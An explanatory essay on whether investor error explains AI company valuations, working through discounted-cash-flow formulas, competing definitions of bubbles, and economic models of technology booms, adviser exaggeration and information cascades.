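# Investor expertise and AI company valuations, and how bubbles form around uncertain technologies

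## What would count as investor error

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, or make the chips it runs on, are among the world's most valuable. The AI developer Anthropic ended its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors and specialists disagree about how much the technology will earn, and some people think investors have mispriced these companies because they do not understand what they are buying.

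Testing that explanation requires defining a wrong price, which is difficult because a crash is not a reliable sign of one. A share can lose 90% of its value without anyone having made a mistake, and it can also stay badly mispriced for years without crashing.

### How a share price relates to future cash

A share is a claim on the cash that a company will pay out in future. Its fundamental value is the sum of the payments one can reasonably expect, each reduced to account for the wait and the risk that it never comes. The discount rate, which determines the size of this reduction, is the yearly return that investors require. At a rate of 8%, an expected payment of $108 a year from now is worth $100 today.

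Suppose a company will pay D dollars a share next year, the payment then grows at a rate g every year for ever, and investors require a return of r. The value today is

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

and, as long as r is larger than g, this endless sum comes to

P = D/(r − g).

With a payment of $4, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, the share is worth 4/0.04, or $100. Multiplying the share price by the number of shares gives the company's market capitalization, so a company with a billion of these shares has a market capitalization of $100 billion. (When a news report calls a company "worth" a trillion dollars, this is usually the figure it means. It is a price, and may or may not be close to fundamental value.)

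If investors expect growth of 6% instead of 4%, the share is worth $200. It is also worth $200 if they expect growth of 4% but accept a return of 6% instead of 8%. Nobody can tell from the price alone which of these has happened, and much of the long dispute over bubbles is about that question.

The formula is crude for a young AI company, which may pay its shareholders nothing for years. Analysts usually forecast the early years one at a time and apply the formula only to later years. Since most of the value then comes from those later years, small disagreements about growth lead to very large disagreements about price.

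### What people mean by a bubble

CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Bursting the Bubble* (2021), a book arguing that bubbles are not common, collects the rival definitions of a bubble. The economist Jean Tirole's is the simplest, that an asset is in a bubble if its price exceeds its fundamental value. A related definition, which goes back to John Maynard Keynes and Nicholas Kaldor, is that a bubble exists when investors will pay more for an asset if they can resell it immediately than they would if they had to keep it forever.

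Historians of finance tend to use "bubble" to mean a steep rise in prices followed by a collapse. William Goetzmann counts a bubble when a national stock market at least doubles and then loses half its value, which anyone can check against a price chart without estimating fundamental value.

Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the idea that market prices reflect all available information, uses a stricter definition. In *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), he defined a bubble as "an irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". If nobody could have forecast the fall, Fama sees no grounds for calling the rise irrational. In a 2016 debate filmed by Chicago Booth Review, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler defined bubbles as prices above a rational valuation, a version of Tirole's definition. Fama replied, "That's great, but what's the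 test of that?"

The "predictable decline" that Fama demands could mean either that a crash is likely or that buyers should expect to lose money on average. Suppose a share is equally likely to rise 70% or fall 50%. There is a 50% chance of a crash, but the buyer can expect to gain 10% on average. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) found a similar pattern in industries whose share prices had shot up. Crashes became much more likely, but average returns afterwards were unremarkable, because some industries never crashed and others kept rising for months before they did. An investor who knew this and bought anyway was taking a risk rather than making an error.

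Investor error is a valuation that was wrong given what people could have known at the time. It differs from a bubble, which for judging investors is most usefully defined as a price held above fundamental value by mistaken beliefs or the hope of resale. A trader who knows that a share is overpriced and buys it to sell to someone else next month is taking part in a bubble without being wrong about the share's value. Investors who value a company at half of what the evidence supports are in error, even if there is no bubble.

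### Why a crash does not prove a mistake

A fair bet can lose, so a loss alone doesn't show that investors made an error. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1,000 a share next year and a nine-in-ten chance of being worth nothing, the right price is $100, ignoring the discount rate. Nine times out of ten, the people who paid that price will lose all of it and appear to have made a mistake.

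Thaler's example in the 2016 debate was the crash of October 1987, when American share prices fell by more than 25% between a Thursday and the following Monday without any news that seemed to justify it. Surely the two prices could not both have been right. Fama answered that people had been talking about a coming recession, which did not happen, and that "in hindsight, every price is wrong". His reply is fair, but it leaves open whether talk of a recession could justify so large a fall.

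A rise in the discount rate can also cause a crash. In the worked example, if investors raise the return they require from 6% to 8%, the share price falls from $200 to $100, even though their forecasts for the company haven't changed.

The way people choose which episodes to study can also make random price movements look like bubbles. In an experiment described in the CFA Institute Research Foundation book, the financial economist Stephen Ross generated ten years of daily share prices at random, found the highest price, and examined the hundred days on either side of it. He repeated this a thousand times, and standard statistical tests showed significant patterns even though the prices were random. Selecting the peak had created the patterns, because prices must have climbed to reach their highest point (at a quickening pace, on average) and drifted down afterwards, which is the shape people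 call a bubble. Fama likes to tell a similar story, repeated in CIO's *You Can't Spot a Bubble, So Don't Even Try, Says Eugene Fama*, in which Stanford professors picked out the bubbles in agricultural price charts, then learned that the data were random.

A list of famous crashes is poor evidence of how often investors get new technologies wrong, because it leaves out the booms that kept going.

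### Every test of prices is also a test of a theory

Judging whether shares were overpriced requires a theory of what return is fair. Suppose an analyst avoids hindsight by picking a group of shares in advance by some rule, and they go on to earn 4% a year while the market earns 8%. They were overpriced only if their buyers should have required more than 4%. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem. "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed", he says in Walker's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, so any test of the market's efficiency also tests the model.

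Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* uses the capital asset pricing model to illustrate the problem. In this standard model, a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the whole market. Researchers have found returns that contradict the model. Either investors price shares wrongly, or the model is wrong about what returns are fair, or both, and the data do not show which.

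AI share prices swing more than the market does, which suggests that buyers should demand a high return. But someone who fears losing a job to AI might sensibly accept a low return on a share that would pay off if that happened, much as people buy fire insurance even though they expect to lose money on it. A low average return on AI shares could therefore be a sign of either error or prudence, depending on which theory is used to judge it.

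The best-known evidence on the market as a whole has the same problem. Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Fama, found that share prices follow a fairly predictable pattern over periods of years, even though nobody can predict them a week ahead, as WESA's *Economics Nobel Nobody Knows What Stocks Are Going to Do Today* (2013) reported. When prices are high relative to dividends, later returns tend to be low. John Cochrane examined this pattern in a 2011 address, which the CFA Institute Research Foundation book goes through in detail. By arithmetic, a high price relative to dividends must be followed by fast dividend growth, low returns, or a price that stays high relative to dividends. In American data from 1947 to 2009, returns over the next fifteen years accounted for essentially all of the variation in prices relative to dividends.

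Cochrane interprets these numbers as showing that investors required lower returns in good times, and got them. The numbers could equally show that investors repeatedly paid too much and were disappointed. Fama and Kenneth French found that the measures which forecast returns on shares also forecast returns on bonds, and that these measures rise and fall with the state of the economy. This supports Cochrane's view, because a mania about companies' prospects would be unlikely to affect the bond market too. But evidence about whole markets does not settle much about one industry.

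A forecast of outright losses would be stronger evidence of error, since an investor who dislikes risk can always hold cash. Even so, it would not prove error. Ben Charoenwong, a finance professor at INSEAD, points out in INSEAD Knowledge's *Are We in an AI Bubble?* that prices can imply negative expected returns either because investors are wrong or because they have come to enjoy risk, and that it is notoriously difficult to tell which.

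The one clean way to show investor error is to find two prices for the same assets. Thaler's favourite example is a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which held nothing in Cuba. It was a closed-end fund, a company that owns other companies' shares and whose own shares trade separately, so anyone could compare its price with the value of its holdings. For years it traded 10 to 15% below that value. Then President Obama announced a plan to relax relations with Cuba, and the price jumped to 70% above the value of the holdings. Investors who could have bought $100 of assets for about $90 were now paying $170, though the assets had not changed in value. No theory of fair returns can justify that price. Fama accepted the case but called it an anecdote rather than evidence about markets in general.

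Greenwood and colleagues agree that such cases test market efficiency far better than bubbles do. An AI developer has nothing like the CUBA fund's list of holdings, because almost all of its value lies in cash it has yet to earn.

### Technical, commercial and financial knowledge

"Investors do not understand AI" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for prices.

Technical knowledge concerns what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what they cost to run. Commercial knowledge concerns who will pay for them, how much, and who keeps the profit after competitors, suppliers and customers take their share. Financial knowledge concerns what the expected cash is worth today, given its timing and risk. Domain expertise covers the technology and the industry, but not finance.

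Technical facts affect D and g in the constant-growth formula only through commercial facts. An engineer may correctly predict that AI will write most of the world's software and still have no idea whether the money will go to model developers, to chipmakers, or to customers through lower prices. Boris Vallée, another of the professors in the INSEAD Knowledge article, has no doubt that AI will change economies profoundly, but he calls the valuations of AI companies "eye-watering" because most of them make no profit. In Charoenwong's account of how a bubble might form, investors make a commercial mistake by projecting recent growth into the indefinite future and forgetting about competition.

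In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings (2026) argue that AI is in a financial bubble. They base this on the gap between what the industry spends and what its customers pay, and their argument would hold even if the systems were as capable as their makers think. If they are right, more technical expertise among investors would not have helped much, and might have made things worse by making the spending look more reasonable.

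The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI's Price Tag* describes a widening divide between the financial views of the two places. People in Silicon Valley may know more about the product, while people on Wall Street may know more about what a given stream of cash is worth. If so, each side could be wrong about the part it knows less well.

### Four links from ignorance to a wrong price

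For a lack of expertise to explain the prices of AI companies, four things have to be true.

1. Investors who control much of the money lack the relevant expertise.
2. Their errors point the same way.
3. Better-informed investors do not offset those errors.
4. Later returns are predictably abnormal as a result, meaning lower or higher than the risk would lead one to expect.

Ignorance is probably the easiest of these to establish, but it is weak evidence that a price is wrong. Suppose a thousand investors of equal weight each misjudge a company's value, with a typical error of 50%. If their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average of their estimates will typically miss by only about 1.6% (50% divided by the square root of 1,000). Amateurs can arrive at a decent price this way, provided pessimists can act on their opinions as easily as optimists can.

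Shared errors do not cancel out, and behavioural economists hold that they are common because overconfidence, greed and fear push many people in the same direction at once, as Chicago Booth's *Fair Game* explains. It is less clear whether this describes investors in AI. Bank of America surveyed 161 fund managers in October 2026, and 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says about 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 while 42% took the opposite view. In the bank's November survey, 34% chose an AI bubble as the top "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026). These managers have considered the possibility of a bubble, yet in October those holding more technology stock than their benchmarks outnumbered those holding less by 37 percentage points, the widest margin since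 August 2020. Some of them may expect to sell in time. Bernstein and Cummings allow for this when they write that investors either believe in the coming profits or "think enough other investors believe".

Even an error that many investors share may not affect the price. Cochrane (2013) gives the standard argument. If there is a sign that a company's future value will be high, traders compete to buy its shares and bid the price up until it reflects the news. By the same logic, knowledgeable traders should sell an overpriced share. On this argument, a fairly small number of experts with enough money could correct everyone else's mistakes, so anyone who attributes a wrong price to ignorance has to explain what stops the experts from correcting it.

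Investor error can be tested by looking at returns, subject to the joint hypothesis problem. Thaler separates two questions that people often confuse, whether prices are right and whether anyone can beat the market. A price may be wrong in a way that no investor can profit from, so a failure to find abnormal returns does not prove that prices were right. Abnormal returns would not show that ignorance was the cause either, because experts can share a mistake too. Evidence of ignorance would be investors who know the field doing better than those who do not.

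The shared error in the four links can also be pessimism. If the evidence supports growth of 6% and investors who have never used the product assume 4%, they will pay $100 for the share in the worked example when it is worth $200. That mistake would show up years later as unusually high returns rather than as a crash, and most people would attribute those returns to the company's success.

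## How uncertainty alone can raise the price of a new technology

Uncertainty about how fast the earnings from a new technology will grow should often make investors pay more for a share. Under the constant-growth formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 10% and growth certain to be 5%, the share is worth 20 times the dividend. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, it still averages 5%, but the share is worth 12.5 times the dividend at 2% and 50 times at 8%. The average is 31.25 times, which is 56% more than when growth is certain.

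### Why doubt about growth adds value

The extra value comes from compounding. A payment of $1 that grows at 5% a year reaches $4.32 after thirty years. At 2% it reaches $1.81 and at 8% it reaches $10.06, and the average of those two is $5.94. Fast growth adds more than slow growth takes away, so a wider spread of possible growth rates raises the expected payment even if the average growth rate stays the same. Mathematicians call this relationship convex because a graph of value against growth curves upwards. The effect doesn't depend on investors enjoying risk. An analyst who puts only the average growth rate into the formula will value the share at 20 times the payment, which is too low.

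Uncertainty alone can raise the price only if two conditions hold. The uncertainty must be about growth over many years, because good and bad years that cancel out do not compound in the same way. The discount rate must also stay the same. That is a reasonable assumption when the uncertainty is about one company, because investors who own shares in many companies can largely ignore it, but it is less reasonable when the uncertainty is about the whole economy.

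When growth is uncertain, a modest change of opinion can also move prices a lot. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share whose growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, again with a discount rate of 10%. The share is worth 55.56 times its payment. If the odds shift to 60–40 in favour of slow growth, its value falls 16%, to 46.67 times the payment.

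This argument is easy to abuse. In the same example, nine-tenths of the 55.56 comes from the possibility that the company grows at 9% forever. The value rises without limit as the growth rate approaches the discount rate, so anyone can justify a high price by assuming a small chance of very fast growth.

### Did Nasdaq prices require irrational investors?

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index that includes many technology companies, rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, and fell back to 1,114 in October 2002. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, Pástor and Veronesi (2004) asked whether the shares had been overpriced at the peak. They answered "Not necessarily", and kept that answer in the journal version (Pástor and Veronesi, 2006).

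Other economists had argued that internet companies' earnings would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their prices. Pástor and Veronesi replied that this calculation treats growth as known. If a share has a discount rate of 20% and costs 50 times its dividend, a known growth rate would have to be 18% to justify the price. An average of 13.06% is enough if growth could be anywhere in a range with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. But this result depends heavily on the top of the range, which runs from about 6% to just under 20%. Over 60% of the price comes from the top percentage point, where growth almost equals the discount rate.

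Their actual estimate uses a more robust model. Because many technology companies paid no dividends, the model compares companies' market value with their book value, which is roughly what the accounts show as belonging to shareholders. For Nasdaq as a whole, this market-to-book ratio was 8.55 at the peak. The model assumes that Nasdaq companies earn more on their book value than older companies do, but by an uncertain margin. This advantage lasts 20 years on average before competitors eliminate it.

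Pástor and Veronesi then calculated how much uncertainty about the margin would produce the prices of March 2000. The table shows their results for an expected margin of 3 percentage points a year and an equity premium of 3%. The equity premium is the extra yearly return investors require on shares over safe assets. Volatility measures how much returns vary over a year.

| Expected profit margin over older companies | Market-to-book ratio | Volatility |
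|---|---|---|
| 3 points, known for certain | 4.87 | 24.5% |
| 3 points, standard deviation of 3 | 7.41 | 40.4% |
| 3 points, standard deviation of 3.38 | 8.55 | 46.7% |
| Actual Nasdaq figures | 8.55 | 41.5% in March 2000, 47.0% on average in 2000 |

A standard deviation of 3.38 points matches the price and nearly matches the volatility. Pástor and Veronesi regard this as the main reason to think the figure plausible. They also found that, among 2,691 individual companies, those whose prices required the most uncertainty to explain tended to have the most volatile shares.

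The result depends on investors having been optimistic about Nasdaq companies' future profits. At the end of 1999, these companies were earning about 10% on their book value, compared with almost 19% for companies on the older exchanges. If investors had expected Nasdaq companies to be no more profitable than others, explaining the price would have required enough uncertainty to raise volatility to 86%, about twice the actual figure. With an equity premium of 6% instead of 3%, that volatility would have been 97%. If competitors took 15 years to arrive instead of 20, investors would have had to expect Nasdaq companies' return on book value to exceed that of other companies by about 5 percentage points.

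Pástor and Veronesi defend the optimism partly by pointing to stock analysts, who forecast long-term earnings growth of 28.8% for the average Nasdaq company and 15.1% for the average company elsewhere. But if investors were too optimistic, the analysts may have been too.

Some companies' prices were harder to justify than others. Yahoo's price made sense if investors expected a margin of 4 points and saw about a 1-in-152 chance that it would match the profitability Microsoft had achieved over the previous twelve years. Amazon's price made sense only if investors expected a margin of about 10 points for 15 years. The company was then losing more than its book value each year.

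The model fits the crash better. Nasdaq's profitability fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. Given how unsure investors were, Pástor and Veronesi calculate that this news should have cut the expected margin from 3 points to 0.9, and the market-to-book ratio from 6.9 to 3.4, close to the 3.5 it actually fell to.

A rational explanation is therefore possible, but it may not be the correct one. A speculative mania would also produce high, volatile prices, so the match with volatility does not show which explanation is correct. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the prices can be explained without assuming investors were irrational, not that investors were fully rational.

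### What changes when a technology spreads to the whole economy

A technology that might transform the economy puts everyone's income at risk, including that of people who own none of the shares. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models how this risk affects stock prices. Interest in the paper revived with the AI boom, and Advisor Perspectives reported that it won a finance prize in 2025 and was the subject of a conference at MIT.

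The model has a large old economy, which produces almost all wealth, and a tiny new economy that uses the new technology. A single risk-averse investor, representing everyone, owns both. Switching the old economy to the new technology would change its average productivity by an unknown amount, ψ. At first, ψ is as likely to be negative as positive. Its standard deviation is 4 percentage points a year, compared with an average productivity of about 12%.

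The investor learns about ψ by watching the new companies. When they produce more than expected, the estimate of ψ goes up, and the doubt around it shrinks as time passes. After eight years the investor decides, once and irreversibly, whether the old economy should switch. It is worth switching if the estimate of ψ is at least

−ln(1 − κ)/A + ½(γ − 1)Aσ²

where κ is the cost of switching as a share of the economy's capital, γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, σ is the remaining doubt about ψ, and A is slightly less than the number of years left before the model ends in year 30. With the authors' settings, this hurdle is about 4 percentage points. Most of it comes from the second term, which compensates for risk. The chance of clearing it is only about 2% when the technology first appears.

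While a switch is unlikely, a disappointing ψ would hurt only the tiny new economy. The investor can ignore a risk that small, so the discount rate stays low and uncertainty about ψ raises the price, as in the growth formula. Once a switch becomes likely, a disappointing ψ would make everyone poorer. Shares in the new companies would then do badly just when people most needed the money, so the investor demands a higher return for holding them. The risk has changed from company-specific to systematic, so it moves with the whole economy and the investor cannot remove it by holding many assets.

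Good news about the technology therefore raises the price by increasing expected profits, but also lowers it by making a switch more likely, which raises the discount rate. The effect on profits is stronger at first, and the effect on the discount rate is stronger near the decision. In a version with a six-year wait, which Pástor and Veronesi chose to resemble the spread of the internet, the new companies' market value rises fivefold on average and then halves, even though nobody in the model makes a mistake.

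Investors in the model cannot see the fall in prices coming. Pástor and Veronesi ran 50,000 simulations, and on average across all of them, investors earned the returns they had expected. The rise and fall appeared only when Pástor and Veronesi picked out the small fraction of simulations in which the economy ended up switching to the new technology. In those, repeated good news about productivity turned the switch from unlikely to certain, but an investor halfway through could not have known whether the good news would continue. Historians make the same kind of selection when they study railways and the internet but not airships, much as Stephen Ross did when he picked out the peaks in random price charts.

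### The evidence from railways and the internet

If the model is right, the beta of new-technology shares, which measures how strongly they move with the rest of the market, should rise as adoption approaches. Pástor and Veronesi considered this a useful test because theories of investor irrationality give little reason to expect such a rise.

For the internet, they compared Nasdaq with the older American exchanges from 1992 to 2005. Nasdaq's beta doubled from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002. Both groups of shares stopped falling in October 2002. American productivity growth then rose from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004, as would be expected if companies had just adopted a better technology.

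The railway data run from 1830 to 1861 but are thin, with no more than five usable railway shares in any month before 1848. The beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, then fell to about 1.0 soon after 1857, around the time railways began to expand west of the Mississippi. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58% and other shares by 34%. A banking panic in 1857 also pushed prices down.

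Both cases have a further weakness. Nobody recorded when the American economy "adopted" railways or the internet, so Pástor and Veronesi infer the date largely from how the shares behaved. It is therefore not very surprising that beta peaks at the right time.

They also acknowledge that their model cannot explain overinvestment, such as the optical fibre that companies laid in the 1990s but never used, because investors in the model put almost nothing into the new technology before adopting it. They accept that irrationality may have contributed to both the overinvestment and the share prices.

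### The price fall depends on a fixed date

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (March 2026), Gutierrez and Ready argue that the model's predicted crash comes from a simplification. In the model, the investor gets one chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance, whereas real businesses can adopt a technology whenever they like.

Pástor and Veronesi also solved a version in which the investor chooses the adoption date, and they reported that it behaved very similarly to the fixed-date version. However, they published only market-to-book ratios for it, not share prices. Gutierrez and Ready reran the original code and calculated the prices. They found that prices rose and then fell abruptly just before adoption when the date was fixed, but rose steadily throughout when the investor could choose it.

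A market-to-book ratio can fall while the share price rises, if book value grows faster than the price. If book value goes from $10 to $20 a share and the ratio falls from 4 to 3, the price goes from $40 to $60. In the free-timing version, the ratio falls because the new companies have had an exceptional run of profits, which investors expect to fade. The main lesson Advisor Perspectives draws from Pástor and Veronesi's work is that the valuation ratios of AI shares will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer, but that could happen without shareholders losing money.

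To explain the difference between the two versions, Gutierrez and Ready derived an approximate formula for the price M of the new companies:

ln M ≈ ln M₀ + (W/τ) × A²γσ²

Here M₀ is what the price would be if the whole economy adopted the technology immediately, W is the expected number of years until adoption, τ is the number of years left in the model, and the other symbols are as before. The longer the expected wait, the less systematic risk the shares carry and the higher their price. Good news raises M₀ because it means higher profits, but it also shortens the expected wait. The price can fall only if a little good news shortens that wait a lot.

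A fixed decision date makes it possible for good news to lower the price. Suppose the decision comes in year 8. If the technology fails then, it can never be adopted, which for pricing purposes is the same as adoption in year 30, when the model ends. If good news shortly before the decision raises the chance of adoption from 20% to 80%, the expected adoption date moves from year 25.6 to year 12.4. The discount rate rises sharply, and the price drops.

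There is no such cliff when adoption can happen at any time, because a technology that falls short of the hurdle this year may clear it next year. The hurdle also generally falls over time as uncertainty about the technology shrinks. From early in the boom, each piece of good news brings adoption slightly closer, so the discount rate rises gradually and rising profits outweigh its effect throughout.

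Gutierrez and Ready tried sixteen combinations of risk aversion, switching costs and profit behaviour, and none produced a price fall with free timing. They eventually got one by making investors much more averse to risk and letting shocks to profits fade by half in under six months, instead of about two years as in the original. Even then, prices fell only for technologies at least four standard deviations better than investors had first expected. Gutierrez and Ready consider those settings implausible.

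Gutierrez and Ready also tested the 2009 model against real prices. If rising systematic risk causes a crash, prices should start falling while profits are still improving. They took the fifth of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales at the end of 1996 and followed those companies' share prices, earnings and analysts' earnings forecasts. Profitability fell as prices collapsed. This is evidence against the model as an explanation of the dot-com crash, but it fits Pástor and Veronesi's earlier account, in which bad news about profits brought prices down.

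Gutierrez and Ready followed the companies held by five AI-focused funds from October 2022 to December 2025. Prices and profitability rose together. Other researchers had found about 70% of firms using AI, so Gutierrez and Ready argue that adoption was far enough along that the price fall would have started if it was coming. They conclude that if AI shares do crash, rising systematic risk from adoption is unlikely to be the reason.

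The AI test is weaker than the dot-com test. Gutierrez and Ready admit that nobody can measure the probability of economy-wide adoption, and a firm that uses AI may be far from reorganising itself around it. They also chose the companies from the funds' holdings in January 2026, which probably favours shares that had already done well, though they report similar results with other sets of AI shares.

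Their criticism does not affect the simpler point about convexity. Uncertainty about long-run growth can still justify a high price, and that price can fall if profits disappoint.

### Investing for fear of falling behind

Rational investors may also invest so much in a technology that their expected return is negative. This can happen in DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer's *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (2007), even though the investors dislike risk and understand the odds. The riskier the technology, the more they overinvest.

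People compete for things in limited supply, such as houses in a particular town, so what their money will buy depends on how rich their neighbours are. "Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich," DeMarzo told Rigoglioso (2007), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school.

Suppose $100 put into a new technology has a one-in-eight chance of becoming $700 and otherwise becomes worthless. The expected result is $87.50, so the bet loses money on average. But if all your neighbours take it and you don't, a win will push house prices so high that you will have to move away. If you join them and the bet fails, the loss will hurt less because your neighbours will be poorer too and houses will be cheaper. The bet works like insurance against being priced out, and it becomes more attractive as more of your neighbours take it.

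*Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2008) applied the idea to share prices. In its model, investors crowd into risky shares and drive down the return they can expect. An investor who knows a share is overpriced may still buy it, because staying out is also risky.

This helps explain the overinvestment that Pástor and Veronesi could not. Rigoglioso reports that telecommunications companies laid so much unnecessary fibre in the late 1990s that by 2003 the value of fibre-optic networks had fallen more than 90% from its peak. The example fits the theory, but it would also fit if the companies had misjudged demand. The three economists' studies are theoretical and do not measure how much of any real boom came from this fear.

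Investors can also make the same mistake by learning from one another. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who each have a little private information about a new technology and also watch what others do. If the technology is unproductive but the early information happens to be too favourable, a boom and bust can follow even though everyone reasons correctly from what they know.

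### When expertise would have made a difference

Investors in these models can pay high prices and lose a lot of money even if they make the best use of what they could know. Expertise would have helped them only if it could have resolved some of the uncertainty in advance.

The share in the earlier example is worth either 12.5 or 50 times its payment, depending on how fast the company grows. If nobody can tell which, 31.25 times the payment is the right price, and half the time buyers will lose 60% once the growth rate is known. If specialists can tell by examining the product, that price was too high from the start for a slow-growing company and too low for a fast-growing one.

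Ignorance can also inflate a price even when no one is too optimistic about average growth. Suppose specialists have good reason to think that growth will be close to 5%, which makes the share worth about 20 times its payment. An outsider who thinks 2% and 8% are equally likely expects the same average growth, but would pay 31.25 times the payment because they mistake a gap in their own knowledge for uncertainty about the company.

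## How advice misleads when few people understand the technology

Investors who cannot judge a new technology can ask an adviser, but they must first work out which advisers understand it. A good adviser may exaggerate to convince investors that he or she does. *Advisors and Asset Prices* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2007) showed that such exaggeration can push a share's price above its fundamental value even if every adviser means well. The paper's model is probably the closest economists have come to formalizing the claim that investors misprice what they do not understand.

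### Why a well-meaning expert would exaggerate

The model has one share in a new technology. Its value θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, treated here as $0 to $100. Some advisers are experts, who can see θ and may report any figure s. They dislike lying, so a false report carries a penalty of c(s − θ)², and doubling an exaggeration quadruples the penalty. The other advisers, whom Hong and colleagues call "old fogies", do not understand the technology. They can only report aθ, where a is a fraction below 1, and they believe these low estimates.

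Each investor hears from one adviser and does not know which kind of adviser that is. Smart investors know that both kinds exist and adjust for this when they read the adviser's report. Naive investors take the report at face value.

Suppose a is 0.6. An old fogy reports $30 for a share worth $50, and only $60 even for one worth $100, so any report of $60 or more must come from an expert. If an expert truthfully reports $50, a smart client would take her for an old fogy looking at a share worth $83. If she reports $60 instead, the client knows that she understands the technology.

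An adviser cares about being known as an expert because she will have to advise other people later. Suppose a project costs $50, and she knows that it will return only $45. If her clients know she is an expert, she can tell them $45 and they will turn it down. If they are unsure, the smart ones will suspect that she is an old fogy undervaluing a $75 project, and they will invest. To stop them, she might have to lie and say something like $34. Hong and colleagues give the example of Louis Gerstner, who came to IBM from American Express and RJR Nabisco. They say he had to overstate his objections to projects before IBM's engineers would drop them.

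If the reputation is worth V to her, she will exaggerate as long as the lie costs less than V. That is true whenever θ lies between a and a lower threshold

θ* = a − √(V/c).

With V = 0.04 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or $40. Below $40, the lie needed to reach $60 is too big to be worth telling, and above $60 the truth is enough to prove her expertise.

| True value | Old fogy's report | Expert's report | Price, if experts have enough naive clients |
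|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $18 | $30 | $30 |
| $45 | $27 | $60 | $60 |
| $50 | $30 | $60 | $60 |
| $70 | $42 | $70 | $70 |

In the model, experts exaggerate more when they are rarer. If half of all advisers are experts, half of investors are smart and the later projects cost $50, V is about 0.04 for an expert who expects 39 future clients, and it is worth exaggerating by up to $20. If only a tenth of advisers are experts, that limit rises to $25.

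### When the exaggeration reaches the price

Investors in the model cannot sell short, that is, sell borrowed shares to profit if the price falls. Those who think the share is overpriced can only choose not to own it, so the most optimistic group sets the price if it has enough money to buy all the shares.

If all investors are smart, experts exaggerate but nobody is fooled. Someone who hears an estimate of $60 knows the true value is between $40 and $60, and the price is right on average.

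If all investors are naive, experts have no reason to exaggerate, because their clients will believe them anyway. The old fogies' clients also believe the pessimistic advice they get, so the price tends to be too low. But if the experts' clients can afford to buy every share, as Hong and colleagues assume in their formal results, the pessimists drop out of the market and the price is right.

The price can be too high only when there are both smart and naive investors, because smart investors give experts a reason to exaggerate and naive investors believe the exaggeration. In the example, experts' naive clients pay $60 for a share worth $50. Smart investors know that $60 is probably too much, but they cannot push the price down without short selling.

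Neither the smart investors in the model nor the naive ones can see θ. The smart ones differ only in understanding why advisers say what they say, so investors could avoid the pricing error without learning anything about the technology. Adding smart investors can make things worse for a while, because experts then have more reason to exaggerate.

Hong and colleagues also considered "dreamers", advisers who can only give estimates that are too high. When there are dreamers, experts prove themselves by being cautious. Suppose a dreamer takes the true value and adds 70% of the gap between it and $100, so no dreamer reports less than $70. An expert who sees a share worth $75 may report $70 to show she is not a dreamer. The price is still too high, because a dreamer's naive clients hear $92.50 and pay it. Without short selling, unjustified optimism moves the price more easily than unjustified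 pessimism.

Some shares are overpriced in both versions of the model, but which ones depends on the assumptions. In the basic version, old fogies cannot exaggerate, and shares with middling prospects are overpriced. Hong and colleagues also solved a version in which old fogies can exaggerate at a cost and smart investors can compare everyone's reports. In that version, the shares with the best prospects are overpriced. This version depends on what investors would conclude from reports that no adviser is expected to make, and Hong and colleagues call it more fragile.

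### Copying investors who seem to know more

Investors can also learn by watching what other people buy. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a model in which people decide one after another whether to do something, such as invest. Say the investment costs $50 and is equally likely to pay $100 or nothing. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier people did but not their clues. Suppose the investment will pay nothing.

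1. The first person happens to get a good clue and invests.
2. The second gets a bad clue. She can tell that the first person's clue was good, so the two cancel out. She tosses a coin and invests.
3. The third also gets a bad clue. But he sees two people who have invested, the first of whom certainly had a good clue and the second of whom probably did. He puts the chance of success at 57% and invests.
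4. The fourth knows that the third would have invested whatever his clue was, so she learns nothing from his decision. She is in the same position as he was and invests too, as does everyone after her.

This is an information cascade. Thousands of people may invest even though two of the first three had evidence against investing. With clues of this quality, the queue settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, not much better than the 30% error rate of one person deciding alone. If people could see each other's clues, a long queue would almost always settle on the right choice.

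The same process can leave a good technology without funding, since two early refusals are enough to put everyone else off. A small piece of public news can also reverse a cascade, because the people in it know that it rests on very little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for booms and crashes.

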